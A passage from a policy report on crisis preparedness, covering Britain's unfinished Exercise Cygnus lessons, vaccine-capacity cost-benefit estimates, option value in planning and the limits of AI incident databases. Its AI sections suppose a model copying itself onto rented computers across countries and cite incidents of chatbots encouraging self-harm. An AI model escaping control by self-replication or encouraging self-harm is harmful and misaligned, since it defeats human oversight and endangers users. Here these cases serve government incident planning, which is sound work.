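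Ministers set up a board to act on the lessons by a deadline in 2018. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete. The unfinished work included social care, although the exercise had shown that care homes would struggle if hospitals moved patients into them. The national association of local councils obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body went to court. Hallett concludes that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves", which is consistent with Ledesma and colleagues' finding of a weak correlation between exercises and mortality.

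South Korea had used its experience of MERS to build a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, and it began to find and isolate infected people in January 2020. The comparison suggests that Britain could have done better, but South Korea had learned from a real outbreak, not only from a rehearsal.

The people who run an inquiry also know which disaster happened. Hallett says that investment in mass testing and tracing would "plainly have been worthwhile", but the report does not estimate how many deaths it would have prevented. The head of the government's emergency planning unit told the inquiry that the unit lacked the staff to plan for several pandemic scenarios. Some of the work that displaced pandemic planning also proved useful. Preparations for leaving the European Union had given the government about 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of critical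 medicines. Hallett's recommendation to plan for a range of scenarios depends little on hindsight, because SARS and MERS had already shown that a coronavirus could cause a serious epidemic.

### What would apply to a scorecard of AI readiness

In 2019, Britain could have met pandemic versions of the response-capacity criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*. It had a strategy, a joint readiness board, a large exercise (Cygnus) and a published review of the 2009 influenza pandemic. A scorecard of how many Cygnus lessons officials had implemented, and by what date, would have been much less reassuring.

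The same weakness would probably affect any AI scorecard that relies on public documents or on governments' descriptions of themselves. Outsiders can easily find and count plans and laws, but they have a harder time judging whether a response team is any good, particularly if its work is secret. Governments that want a high score also have a reason to publish plans before they hire the people to carry them out.

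A government can have a capacity and still be unable to use it in time, and this is at least as true for AI as for pandemics. It might employ skilled model testers who cannot get access to a dangerous model for three weeks, or have the legal power to suspend a service but no official who knows whom to call at the cloud company. It would be better to measure how many hours it takes to give testers access or suspend a service than to record that the team and the law exist.

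A single overall score would also hide whether a country had prepared for the wrong threat. A team that can help hospitals recover from an AI-assisted cyberattack may be of little use when a model has copied itself onto computers in several countries. A scorecard could instead rate readiness separately for several kinds of AI incident. It could include some of medium size, because Britain's plans covered a very large pandemic and a very small outbreak but nothing in between.

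The problem of missing data would apply almost unchanged to AI incidents. A country that requires companies to report AI incidents will record more of them than one that doesn't, so it may look less safe. The finding on trust is harder to apply. Slowing COVID-19 required millions of people to change their behaviour, whereas a few companies and technicians could contain some AI incidents. In those cases, trust between companies and officials might matter more than trust among the public.

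AI scorecards will probably be much harder to check against real events than pandemic scorecards. COVID-19 reached almost every country within two years, so researchers had up to 183 countries to compare, and they still disagree about whether the scores predicted anything. A severe AI incident might affect only one country, or begin at one company whose home government has to handle most of the response. Until there are more cases, a high AI readiness score can show that a government has fewer obvious gaps, but not how much smaller its losses would be.

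## How do economists now estimate the losses that pandemic preparation avoids?

Since COVID-19, economists have begun to calculate how much of a pandemic's damage a programme would prevent, a share that earlier studies had to assume. In one of the most detailed calculations, *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate that pandemics will cost the world an average of $712 billion a year. They estimate that spending $60 billion on vaccine production capacity initially and $5 billion a year after that would bring an expected net gain of $504 billion. The gain stays positive under large changes to the inputs, but it depends on a working vaccine arriving quickly and on estimates of pandemic risk that differ tenfold between research teams.

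### How often pandemics come and how bad they are

Severe pandemics are too rare for a few decades of records to show how often they occur, and medicine changes too much over several centuries for old frequencies to apply. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) therefore estimated severity and frequency from different periods. They collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600, fewer than half of which have a known death toll, and measured severity in deaths per year per 1,000 people worldwide. They estimated severity from the 395 epidemics up to 1945, because vaccines and modern treatments cut many later ones short. They estimated today's frequency using only the years 2000 to 2019.

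Their curve gives the probability H that an epidemic, once it has begun, reaches an intensity of at least i:

H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.41 × (i − 0.001) ÷ 0.0113]^(−1/1.41)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics that exceed the smallest size the records reliably capture, which today would be about 8,000 deaths a year. The curve has a fat tail, meaning that among large epidemics, one ten times as intense as another is still about a fifth as likely.

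Glennerster and colleagues find a detectable epidemic in seven of the last 20 years of their data, so they multiply H by 7/20 to get a yearly probability. For COVID-19 they use an intensity of 0.32, close to the officially recorded death rate, and get a probability of about 1% a year, or once in 105 years. But their table lists 21.3 million COVID-19 deaths over three years. At that death toll, the intensity would be about 0.9 and such a pandemic would occur once in 200 years.

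The method assumes that the mix of small and large epidemics has stayed the same since 1600. If modern medicine prevents large epidemics more often than small ones, the curve overstates the danger. Marani and colleagues also excluded epidemics that were still going on, including HIV, which lowers the estimated danger. When Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022) added HIV in the first version of their paper, their estimate of the annual loss rose from $808 billion to more than $2 trillion.

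The curve also needs an upper limit, since nobody knows whether it holds for pandemics worse than any on record. Glennerster and colleagues cap intensity at 17.8, which corresponds to the highest credible estimate of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic, 100 million. They treat any worse pandemic as if it had that intensity.

### Deaths, output and schooling

They value deaths using a single worldwide value of a statistical life, $1.3 million, whereas Fan and colleagues had used lower values for poorer countries.

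For lost output, they fitted a line to five outbreaks (the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19):

yearly output loss, as % of world output = 2.09 × i^0.46

On the fitted line, doubling a pandemic's intensity raises the output loss by only 38%. The line fits the five pandemics well on a logarithmic scale, but it is inaccurate for the two that matter most. It underestimates the loss from COVID-19, at about 1.2% of world output a year against an estimated 3.6%, and overestimates the loss from the 1918 pandemic, at about 4.7% against 2.0%. A pandemic's economic cost depends on how people and governments react as well as on how many people it kills, and five cases are too few to separate the two effects.

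To account for lost schooling, Glennerster and colleagues add 72 cents of lost lifetime earnings for every dollar of lost output. They base this ratio on COVID-19, which cost an estimated $13.8 trillion in output and, through school closures, will cost pupils at least $10 trillion in lifetime earnings. They leave out the suffering of the sick and the misery of isolation, which would raise the total.

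Deaths account for $519 billion of the $712 billion, output for $112 billion and schooling for $81 billion. The total is easy to misread, because it isn't the expected loss for any particular year. In 2021, the base year, the expected loss was about $427 billion. Glennerster and colleagues assume that income per person, and with it the value of a life, grows by 1.6% a year, so later pandemics cost more. They then convert this rising series into a constant yearly sum with the same present value, using a discount rate of 4%:

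$427 billion × 4 ÷ (4 − 1.6) = $712 billion

Fan and colleagues did not adjust their pre-pandemic estimate of $570 billion for growth in this way, so it is fairer to compare it with $427 billion.

### What the programme would add

The world needed about two years from the detection of COVID-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70% of its population. Most of that time went on expanding production after regulators had approved the vaccines. Companies have little reason to build spare factories in advance. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Castillo and colleagues, whom Glennerster and colleagues cite, put the social value of capacity to make one more course a year at $5,800 in early 2021. (A course is all the doses one person needs.)

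The proposed programme would pay for capacity to make an extra 24 billion vaccine courses a year. This is several courses for every person in the world, because much of the capacity would be set up for vaccines that fail. Glennerster and colleagues assume a 20% chance that no vaccine works at all. If one type does work, they assume that 30% of the capacity for that type can start at once, 40% can switch over after two to six months, and the rest is useless in that pandemic. Between pandemics, owners could rent the factories out for routine vaccines and recover 70% of the cost.

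Glennerster and colleagues compare the programme with a baseline in which governments still respond to any pandemic at least half as intense as COVID-19 by paying for production before trials finish, and reach a capacity of 4.5 billion courses a year. The programme would vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, about seven months sooner than the baseline. The earliest doses prevent the most harm. Vaccinating the 13% of people at highest risk removes about 40% of the harm, and vaccinating half the population removes 82%. Glennerster and colleagues then halve all these benefits because treatments or contact tracing might already have prevented some of the harm, some people would refuse a vaccine, and the vaccine might work imperfectly.

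The same calculation can be written for any kind of crisis:

avoided loss = the sum, over every year t and every size of crisis i, of p(i) × L(i,t) × [s₁(i) − s₀(i)] ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

net gain = avoided loss − extra cost

L is the loss a crisis would cause with no response, while p and r are the yearly probability and the discount rate, as before. The programme would remove a share s₁ of the loss, but the baseline response would remove s₀ anyway, so only the difference, s₁ − s₀, counts as the programme's benefit. The extra cost is also a present value, net of any money the programme saves during the crisis.

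Glennerster and colleagues apply this only to the next significant pandemic, which has an expected present cost of $8.4 trillion. Their results imply that the programme would remove 9.3% of that loss and the baseline 2.9%:

$8.4 trillion × (9.3% − 2.9%) ≈ $539 billion

$539 billion − $35 billion = $504 billion

The extra cost is only $35 billion because of the rent and because governments would spend $32 billion less on emergency factory-building during the pandemic. The benefit is about 15 times the extra cost, although the programme removes only 6.4% of the loss. The World Bank's lowest assumption in 2012 was that a much broader programme would remove 20%.

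A country could also act alone, which would bring the United States an expected gain of $61 billion, or $183 per person, and Brazil $15 billion, or $70 per person. Other countries would benefit too, because a country with its own factories competes less for scarce supplies and can export vaccine once it has protected its own people. Glennerster and colleagues favour an international agreement because these shared benefits give every government a reason to wait for someone else to pay, but their figures suggest that large countries need not wait for an agreement.

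### Which inputs move the answer most

Glennerster and colleagues changed one input at a time.

| Change | Expected annual loss ($ billion) | Net gain from the programme ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 712 | 504 |
| Probability of a pandemic halved | 356 | 293 |
| Cap on severity halved | 494 | 402 |
| Cap on severity removed | 1,486 | 1,255 |
| Value of a statistical life $1 million | 592 | 399 |
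| Discount rate 2% | 2,136 | 1,045 |
| Discount rate 6% | 582 | 328 |
| Vaccines can prevent 30% of the harm, not 50% | 712 | 288 |
| 20% of capacity ready at once, not 30% | 712 | 425 |
| Each dollar of public money costs society $1.30 | 712 | 494 |

The discount rate has the largest effect on the annual loss, because losses in this estimate grow with income. A pandemic a century from now counts for about two-thirds as much as one today at a discount rate of 2%, but about a tenth as much at 4%.

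Removing the cap on severity has the largest effect on the programme's gain and is also the hardest change to check against evidence, because it means including pandemics worse than any in the data, up to human extinction, and assuming that vaccine factories would reduce their damage by the same proportion as in milder ones.

A single input would have to be extreme to make the programme worse than the baseline. The probability of a pandemic would have to be 20 times lower, or the share of harm that vaccines can prevent would have to fall from 50% to 3%. No positive value of a statistical life, however low, would make the programme worse, because the avoided losses in output and schooling are enough to justify the cost. Several inputs could be wrong at once, but a rough calculation that combines five of the unfavourable values in the table (half the probability, a 6% discount rate, a $1 million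 value of a statistical life, 30% preventable harm and 20% ready capacity) still leaves a gain of around $50 billion.

The history of the estimate gives a better sense of its uncertainty than these tests do. The first version, from October 2022, put the annual loss at $808 billion. In slides from that November, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, attributed about $130 billion of the loss to the European Union. The 2023 figure is lower by only 12%, but large changes in opposite directions lie behind it:

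- The first version counted 12 epidemics in the most recent 20 years of data. After *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), the revised version counts seven, which lowers the yearly risk by about 40%.
- The cap on severity rose from 5.7 to 17.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year, which raises expected deaths by nearly half.
- The value of a death rose from $1.08 million to $1.3 million.

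Expected losses of output and schooling fell by more than a third, while the cost of deaths rose slightly. Although the annual loss fell, the programme's expected gain rose from $409 billion to $504 billion, because the gain counts only the next significant pandemic and the higher cap made that pandemic look worse. A recount of five epidemics and a different estimate for 1918 were enough to change the results this much, so the three-digit precision of either figure means little.

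### How the estimate compares with others

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) simulated outbreaks and their spread instead of fitting a curve to historical data. They expect an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, plus 26,000 from haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. They put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. Glennerster and colleagues' figures imply only about 240,000 deaths a year, and Fan and colleagues had estimated 720,000 from influenza alone. At $1.3 million per death, 2.5 million deaths would cost more than $3 trillion a year before any adjustment for growth.

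Outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is closer, because some of the data and code behind the simulations are commercial secrets. Madhav and colleagues wrote their paper for the second volume of *Disease Control Priorities*, fourth edition, a World Bank series that compares the value for money of health measures. Glennerster, Che and colleagues compare the estimates in another chapter of that volume, *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, and observe that even the lowest is in the hundreds of thousands of deaths a year. That is enough to support the vaccine programme, but a tenfold disagreement matters a great deal to a finance ministry deciding whether to spend on pandemics or some other danger.

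The main spending proposals made since 2020 are based on estimates of what preparedness would cost, not how much of the loss it would prevent. The World Bank and the WHO estimated that a proper system of pandemic preparedness and response would need $31.1 billion a year, in line with the G20 High Level Independent Panel of 2021. Actual spending is on the order of $10 billion. To break even, the proposed system would have to prevent 4.4% of the $712 billion in losses.

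If governments borrowed the initial $60 billion at 4%, the vaccine programme would cost about $7.4 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the $31.1 billion. The two sums can't simply be added, because the G20 panel also called for more vaccine capacity.

### How far to trust the method

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. The programme is worth $735 billion compared with no vaccination campaign at all. Glennerster and colleagues report a gain of $504 billion because their baseline includes the vaccines that governments would make in a pandemic without the programme. Their comparison is fairer, since governments would certainly try to make vaccines. But they assume that the baseline is limited to 4.5 billion courses a year and that no amount of emergency spending could raise this limit. If manufacturers have learned to expand faster, the programme is worth less.

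Factories left over from COVID-19 could also improve the baseline, although probably not by enough. World production of mRNA vaccine, the type that manufacturers can adapt most quickly to a new virus, peaked at 580 million doses a month. At that rate, making two doses each for 70% of the world's population would take more than a year and a half, and owners were already closing some of the plants by 2022.

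The benefits also depend on detecting the virus, designing a vaccine, running the trials and getting doses to clinics, none of which the $60 billion pays for. Glennerster and colleagues halve the benefits to allow for some failures, but the 50% is a judgement. Production seems to have been the right bottleneck to focus on for COVID-19. Nine months after regulators approved the first vaccines, fewer than half the world's people and only 8% of Africans had received one, and Glennerster, Che and colleagues attribute the delay in most countries mainly to short supply. In another pandemic, the main obstacle might be finding a vaccine, and the factories would then stand idle.

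Reserve factories can also fail. During COVID-19, the American company Emergent BioSolutions, which held a contract for reserve capacity, contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and could not deliver as agreed. Money has to be ready too. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, tied the benefits in the first version to both building capacity in advance and securing finance for production.

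This interdependence makes it easy to count a benefit twice. If better surveillance would also bring vaccination forward by two months, supporters of surveillance and supporters of the factories could each take credit for saving the same lives. The formula avoids this only if analysts estimate the programmes together, or add them one at a time and include the earlier ones in the baseline for the later ones.

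An advantage over the older break-even arguments is that the model shows how returns fall as spending rises:

| Initial spending | Capacity added (courses a year) | Net gain | Extra gain per extra dollar of initial spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 12 billion | $303 billion | $10.10 |
| $60 billion | 24 billion | $504 billion | $6.70 |
| $113 billion | 45 billion | $705 billion | $3.80 |

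On these figures the world should spend more than $60 billion. Glennerster and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that much, because they assume that the last factory costs no more to build than the first, whereas a very large programme would probably run short of equipment and skilled staff. They chose 24 billion courses because they considered that size politically and practically plausible, so the model does not determine the right budget.

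Economists can partly check this forecast against COVID-19. The $539 billion of avoided losses is an average over many possible futures, discounted for the time before a pandemic arrives. If an average significant pandemic began today, finishing vaccination seven months sooner would avoid roughly $1.4 trillion in losses. Estimates for COVID-19 are about as high or higher, although they assume a smaller improvement. Athey and colleagues, in a 2022 study that Glennerster and colleagues cite, calculated that reaching April 2021's vaccine capacity three months earlier would have been worth $3 trillion. Castillo and colleagues estimated a value of $1.3 trillion for getting the capacity to make 1.5 billion vaccine courses a year three months earlier.

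The forecast therefore looks cautious, which is consistent with the output formula giving only a third of COVID-19's actual economic cost. But the check is weak, because the estimates for COVID-19 also come from models of a world that nobody observed, and because Glennerster and colleagues took their assumptions about how vaccination reduces harm, and most of their costs, from Castillo and colleagues. If those assumptions are too generous, the forecast and one of the estimates used to check it are wrong in the same direction.

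## What is it worth to be able to respond later?

Being able to respond later is worth a lot if officials will learn more about a threat before they have to commit most of the money, and will still have time to act on what they learn. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Ministers can cite it as a reason to postpone spending, because waiting saves money if the threat fades, or as a reason to build early, because some capacity takes longer to create than a crisis takes to unfold, and a government that doesn't already have it can't choose to use it.

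### Where the idea comes from

Weisbrod (1964) argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that people value services they may never use. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) describes his example of a privately owned park of giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor as much as that visitor would pay and still loses money, so closing the park looks efficient. But people who might visit one day would pay something to keep it open, and the owner has no way to charge them. Weisbrod thought this value was significant for services that people use rarely and unpredictably and that are very expensive to restart after closing, and an emergency response team meets both conditions.

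Zeckhauser (1969), in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, disagreed. People who will have to pay the full worth of a service when they use it gain nothing from using it, so they have no reason to pay for keeping it available. But they would pay to avoid a large loss. Zeckhauser imagined 100 households, each with a $10,000 house and $10,000 of other wealth. One house burns down every year. A fire engine that would stop every fire rents for $12,000 a year, more than the value of the house it would save. He assumed that a dollar matters more to people who have less, and measured this with logarithms. The certain wealth x that a household would find as good as facing the risk is then given by:

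log x = 0.99 × log 20,000 + 0.01 × log 10,000

x ≈ $19,862

Each household would therefore pay $138 to escape a risk that costs $100 on average. Together they would pay $13,815, enough to rent the engine. An insurance pool would be cheaper, at $100 each. But a severe national crisis is more like a single fire that destroys every house at once. A pool would be useless then, because no household would have escaped to help pay for the others.

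Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified an option value that exists even for people who do not mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year. The standard illustration is a forest that officials could clear for farming. Suppose the farmland would be worth £100 million, while the forest is equally likely to be worth £150 million or £20 million, an average of £85 million. Officials who had to decide today would clear it. If they waited for a survey, they would keep the forest if it proved to be worth £150 million and clear it otherwise:

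option value = average value of the best choice in each case − value of the best choice made today

(£150 million + £100 million) ÷ 2 − £100 million = £25 million

If the delay would cost more than £25 million in lost harvests, they should clear the forest now.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a simple version of their model, in which a factory makes one widget a year for ever. The factory costs £1,000. The widget sells for £100 this year, and from next year the price will be either £150 or £50, with equal probability. At a 10% discount rate, building today brings an expected profit of £100, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected £295. The company should therefore wait, even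 though the factory looks profitable today. As quoted in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, Dixit and Pindyck concluded that a company should count the option it gives up as part of the cost of investing.

Waiting has this value only if the decision is hard to reverse and the decision-maker will learn something in the meantime. The second condition often isn't met for rare disasters, because a few quiet years reveal very little about how likely a crisis is. Officials who postpone spending on AI incident preparedness need a better source of information, such as their own tests of AI models, than the absence of incidents.

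### A small core or full capacity

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions and cannot easily undo warming if they delay. A government preparing for AI incidents has the same problem, because it might spend money on a threat that fades or face a crisis with no time left to build the capacity to respond.

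Suppose it has three choices. These figures are hypothetical and ignore discounting.

- Full capacity costs £300 million now and saves £5 billion if a crisis comes.
- A small core costs £60 million now. If warning signs appear, the government spends £240 million more to expand it, in time to save £3 billion.
- Waiting costs nothing and saves nothing, because the government could not build a capacity from scratch in time.

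If p is the chance of a crisis during the life of the capacity, the expected net gains in millions of pounds are:

full capacity = 5,000p − 300

small core = (3,000 − 240)p − 60

| Chance of a crisis | Waiting | Small core | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −£32 million | −£250 million |
| 5% | 0 | £78 million | −£50 million |
| 10% | 0 | £216 million | £200 million |
| 20% | 0 | £492 million | £700 million |

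The core is worth its cost if the chance is above about 2%, and full capacity becomes the better choice above about 11%. Because this range is wide, an official who puts the chance at 3% and a colleague who puts it at 9% can both support the core, although they would disagree about full capacity.

The figures are based on the assumption that warning signs appear before every crisis and at no other time. At a 10% chance of crisis, small departures from this assumption make full capacity the better choice. If only three crises in four came with a warning, the core's value would fall from £216 million to £147 million. The core would also lose its advantage if false warnings led the government to expand in more than about 7% of the cases where no crisis followed, or if the cost of expansion rose from £240 million to more than £400 million. The cost could easily rise that much if several governments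 tried to hire the same specialists at once. At a 5% chance of crisis, the core would remain the best choice after any one of these changes.

For AI incidents, the timing of the warning may be the weakest assumption. Recruiting and vetting a response team takes months, while a model that has begun copying itself onto rented computers might spread in hours. If the warning came only when the incident began, it would be too late to start hiring. Useful warnings would have to come earlier, for example from near misses or tests showing that new models can copy themselves.

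The core should therefore contain whatever takes longest to create, even if the government would need more of other things in a crisis. That probably means a few experienced staff with security clearance, working arrangements with AI and cloud companies, and legal powers. Legal powers are themselves options because officials can hold them without using them. The government can wait to obtain computing power and extra telephone operators if suppliers can provide them within days.

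### Vaccine factories built before the trials ended

During COVID-19, waiting for information caused very large losses. Vaccine companies normally wait for clinical trial results before building large factories, because most vaccines fail. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual delay between approval and large-scale vaccination at six months or more. The alternative is to build "at risk", while the trials are still running.

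Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, explain the benefit with a simple example. A pandemic does $1 trillion of harm a month, and a vaccine ends it once 70% of the world has received a course. If companies build capacity during the trials, vaccination starts and finishes three months sooner, which saves $3 trillion. This matches their more detailed estimate for COVID-19, based on capacity for 3 billion courses a year. Both estimates assume $1 trillion of harm a month, so they are not independent. The $1 trillion figure is twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling.

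Even the most promising vaccines had only a 28.8% chance of success, by an estimate that Athey and colleagues used. They took the cost of capacity as about $10 for each course a year, or $30 billion for 3 billion courses. For a single vaccine made on that scale, these inputs imply:

expected gain from building early = 28.8% × $3 trillion = $864 billion

expected waste if the vaccine fails = 71.2% × $30 billion ≈ $21 billion

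Waiting for the trial results would have avoided the $21 billion of waste at a cost of $864 billion. Building early would have been worthwhile even with only about a 1% chance of success.

A company, by contrast, earns the same fixed price for a course of vaccine whether it delivers in January or April, so it gains little from being early and loses the factory if the vaccine fails. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend that governments pay about 85% of the building costs in advance and offer a bonus for early deliveries. Companies would pay the other 15%, which should discourage those with no realistic chance of success.

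Deciding how many vaccines to support is harder. Similar vaccines tend to fail together, so each additional vaccine raises the chance of at least one success by less than the last. Athey and colleagues estimate that five well-chosen vaccines would have had a 71% chance of producing a success and cost $53 billion, while fifteen would have had an 86% chance and cost $177 billion. The extra spending is worthwhile if finishing three months sooner is worth at least $825 billion.

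They conclude that it was, but they count the benefit to the whole world, while each factory in the example is large enough to vaccinate the United States in three months. They estimate the benefit to the United States alone at about $300 billion, and that estimate is for a different programme, which would spread $55.5 billion across smaller factories for 27 vaccines. The larger programme in the example would therefore make sense only if other countries received much of the benefit.

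Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme, spent $18 billion on six vaccines. Five of them won emergency authorisation in the United States or its equivalent in the European Union, far more than the estimates implied. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts may have been too pessimistic, which would have led them to recommend too many vaccines. They also report that half their recommended American budget would have brought 91% of the net gain. Their analysis therefore supports building early much more strongly than it supports any particular budget.

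A plan to expand in a crisis also depends on having money and supplies at the right moment. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, needed $6.4 billion for manufacturing and related preparations before the end of 2020 and did not get it in time, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*. The European Union had a contract with AstraZeneca for 300 million doses, but the company delivered only a third by the agreed date. Athey and colleagues recommend contracts for factory capacity instead of doses, because a company can fill an order for doses slowly and leave the buyer in a queue. A government that plans to call in a private security firm during an AI incident could face the same problem, so it should check whether its contract reserves named specialists or only promises help when they are free.

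### Drugs bought before the evidence was clear

When Britain stockpiled influenza drugs, officials could have learned more before they spent most of the money. Between 2006–07 and 2012–13 the health department bought nearly 40 million units of the antiviral Tamiflu for £424 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013). The UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* records that the department spent another £136 million on a second antiviral. The department had good reason to buy in advance, because every country would want the drugs at once in a pandemic.

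According to BBC News' *Tamiflu drug bill 'shocking waste of taxpayers' money'*, the government wrote off a quarter of its Tamiflu, including 6.5 million units, worth £74 million, that were written off because of storage problems. More seriously, the National Audit Office found no agreement on whether Tamiflu prevents serious complications and deaths, though there was broad agreement that it shortens illness.

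Reviewers at the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical evidence, were among the main critics, and Pharmafile (2013) reported that the government had built its stockpile despite their doubts. The reviewers spent years trying to obtain the full trial reports, and in 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. They found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Other researchers pointed to lower death rates among hospital patients who took such drugs during the 2009 influenza pandemic. That evidence did not come from randomised trials, so differences between the patients might explain the lower rates. Richard Bacon, a member of the parliamentary committee that examined the purchase, said the size of the stockpile rested on "judgment rather than on evidence", according to the South China Morning Post's *British MPs criticise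 millions spent stockpiling Tamiflu*.

A rough calculation shows why the dispute mattered. Even after adjusting for inflation, £424 million is less than the value of preventing 300 deaths at the current British value of a statistical life. The government's influenza strategy planned for a pandemic that could kill more than 800,000 people. If Tamiflu prevented only 1% of those deaths, the stockpile would be worth buying even if the chance of such a pandemic during the drug's shelf life were about 4%. If it prevented none, the main benefit would be slightly shorter illnesses.

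Nobody could find out when the next pandemic would come, but companies had already tested the drug, and studying their full results would have cost very little compared with £424 million. Waiting for a complete answer would still have been risky, because a pandemic arrived in 2009. A reasonable compromise would have been to buy a first batch early and review the evidence before each later purchase. The National Audit Office similarly says that business cases for stockpiles should use the latest evidence on effectiveness.

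The stockpile also left fewer options than a factory or laboratory would have. Manufacturers can adapt some vaccine factories to a new virus, but influenza antivirals were no use against COVID-19.

### How to avoid counting option value twice

Economists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether option value is a separate benefit. Reiling and Anderson recount a 1967 exchange in which Long objected that Weisbrod's option value was just consumer's surplus (the benefit people get from something beyond what they pay for it), so the expected benefit of a service already includes it. Lindsay replied that people also pay for relief from uncertainty, as they do when they buy insurance.

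Zeckhauser's fire engine example shows that each view is partly right. Of the $138 a household would pay, $100 is the expected loss and $38 is for relief from the risk. An analyst who adds the whole $138 to an expected benefit of $100 counts $100 twice. Adding only the $38 is legitimate, unless the analysis already gives extra weight to benefits that arrive in bad times. The 1.5% discount rate Freeman and Groom proposed for pandemic preparedness would do that, so adding a separate allowance for risk could count the same advantage twice.

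The option value that Arrow and Fisher described should never be an extra line in the accounts. As Freeman and colleagues put it in a passage that the OECD quotes, it is "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures". The small core at a 10% chance of crisis is an example:

£300 million expected saving − £60 million for the core − £24 million expected cost of expansion = £216 million

This sum already includes the benefit of waiting for a warning, because it uses the expected cost of expansion, £24 million, instead of the full cost of £240 million. Adding a separate amount for "flexibility" would count that benefit twice.

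Option value can still be useful to report separately, but it can mean two things. The first is the gain from being able to start with a core and expand later. If the government had to make every decision today, its best choice would be full capacity, worth £200 million, so this flexibility raises the value of the best plan by £16 million, to £216 million. The second is the value of a reliable warning to a government that has already chosen the core. That is £216 million, because expanding without a warning would reduce the plan's expected gain to zero.

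*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows that the environmental and financial versions of option value, which Fisher treated as equivalent, measure different things. The environmental version, from Arrow and Fisher, measures what learning is worth once a government has decided to keep its options open, which is the £216 million. The financial version, from Dixit and Pindyck, measures the net gain from keeping them open, which is the £16 million. A business case that used £216 million as the net gain would overstate it more than thirteenfold.

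That net gain also depends on the probability of a crisis. It is £78 million at a 5% chance and about £106 million at 6%, where full capacity just breaks even. At 20% it is zero, because the government should build everything at once.

Analysts can avoid double counting by writing out each plan in full, including what officials would do with and without a warning. They should enter every cost and saving once, multiplied by its probability, and then compare the totals. If the warning would come from the government's own tests of AI models, the plan should include the cost of the tests it relies on.

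## Can losses from AI incidents be estimated in the same way?

The same approach works only partly for AI incidents. Analysts can describe a particular incident and estimate roughly what it would cost, using past software failures as a guide. They cannot estimate how often severe incidents will happen, because AI has been in wide use for only about four years and is changing quickly. Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but these are mostly ones that journalists noticed, and the entries rarely include losses.

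### What the incident databases count

The larger of the two main public collections, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, contained about 19,660 events by 5 December 2026. The OECD includes hazards (potential harms) as well as incidents, and counts each event once, however minor. Entries from the first two days of December include an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations, fake photographs of two South Korean actors as a couple, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could wipe out humanity.

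The OECD uses language models to select the entries from news reports, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It gives the average number of new events a day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to enter the list as a separate event. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a rise or fall across that date may mean very little.

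The AI Incident Database is much smaller, and editors at a non-profit choose its entries. They accept alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system may have played a part, and their numbering had reached 1,697 by 21 September 2026. They added 148 incidents between May and July, but Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against using clusters among them to measure how often harm occurs. For example, 15 incidents from Kosovo entered the database in one batch because Atherton had noticed fake election videos there and worked back through the local press.

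A raw count mixes three things, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out:

recorded incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

The count can therefore rise while AI becomes safer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, estimates that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Harm per use would then have fallen by about 80% in two years, since (2 ÷ 4.5)² is about 0.2. This assumes that the share of harms reported stayed the same, and Trout and colleagues consider their data too noisy for a strong conclusion.

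The share of incidents that are reported probably varies. News coverage favours large English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), and novel or emotive stories, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). One entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 involving conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Those entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations.

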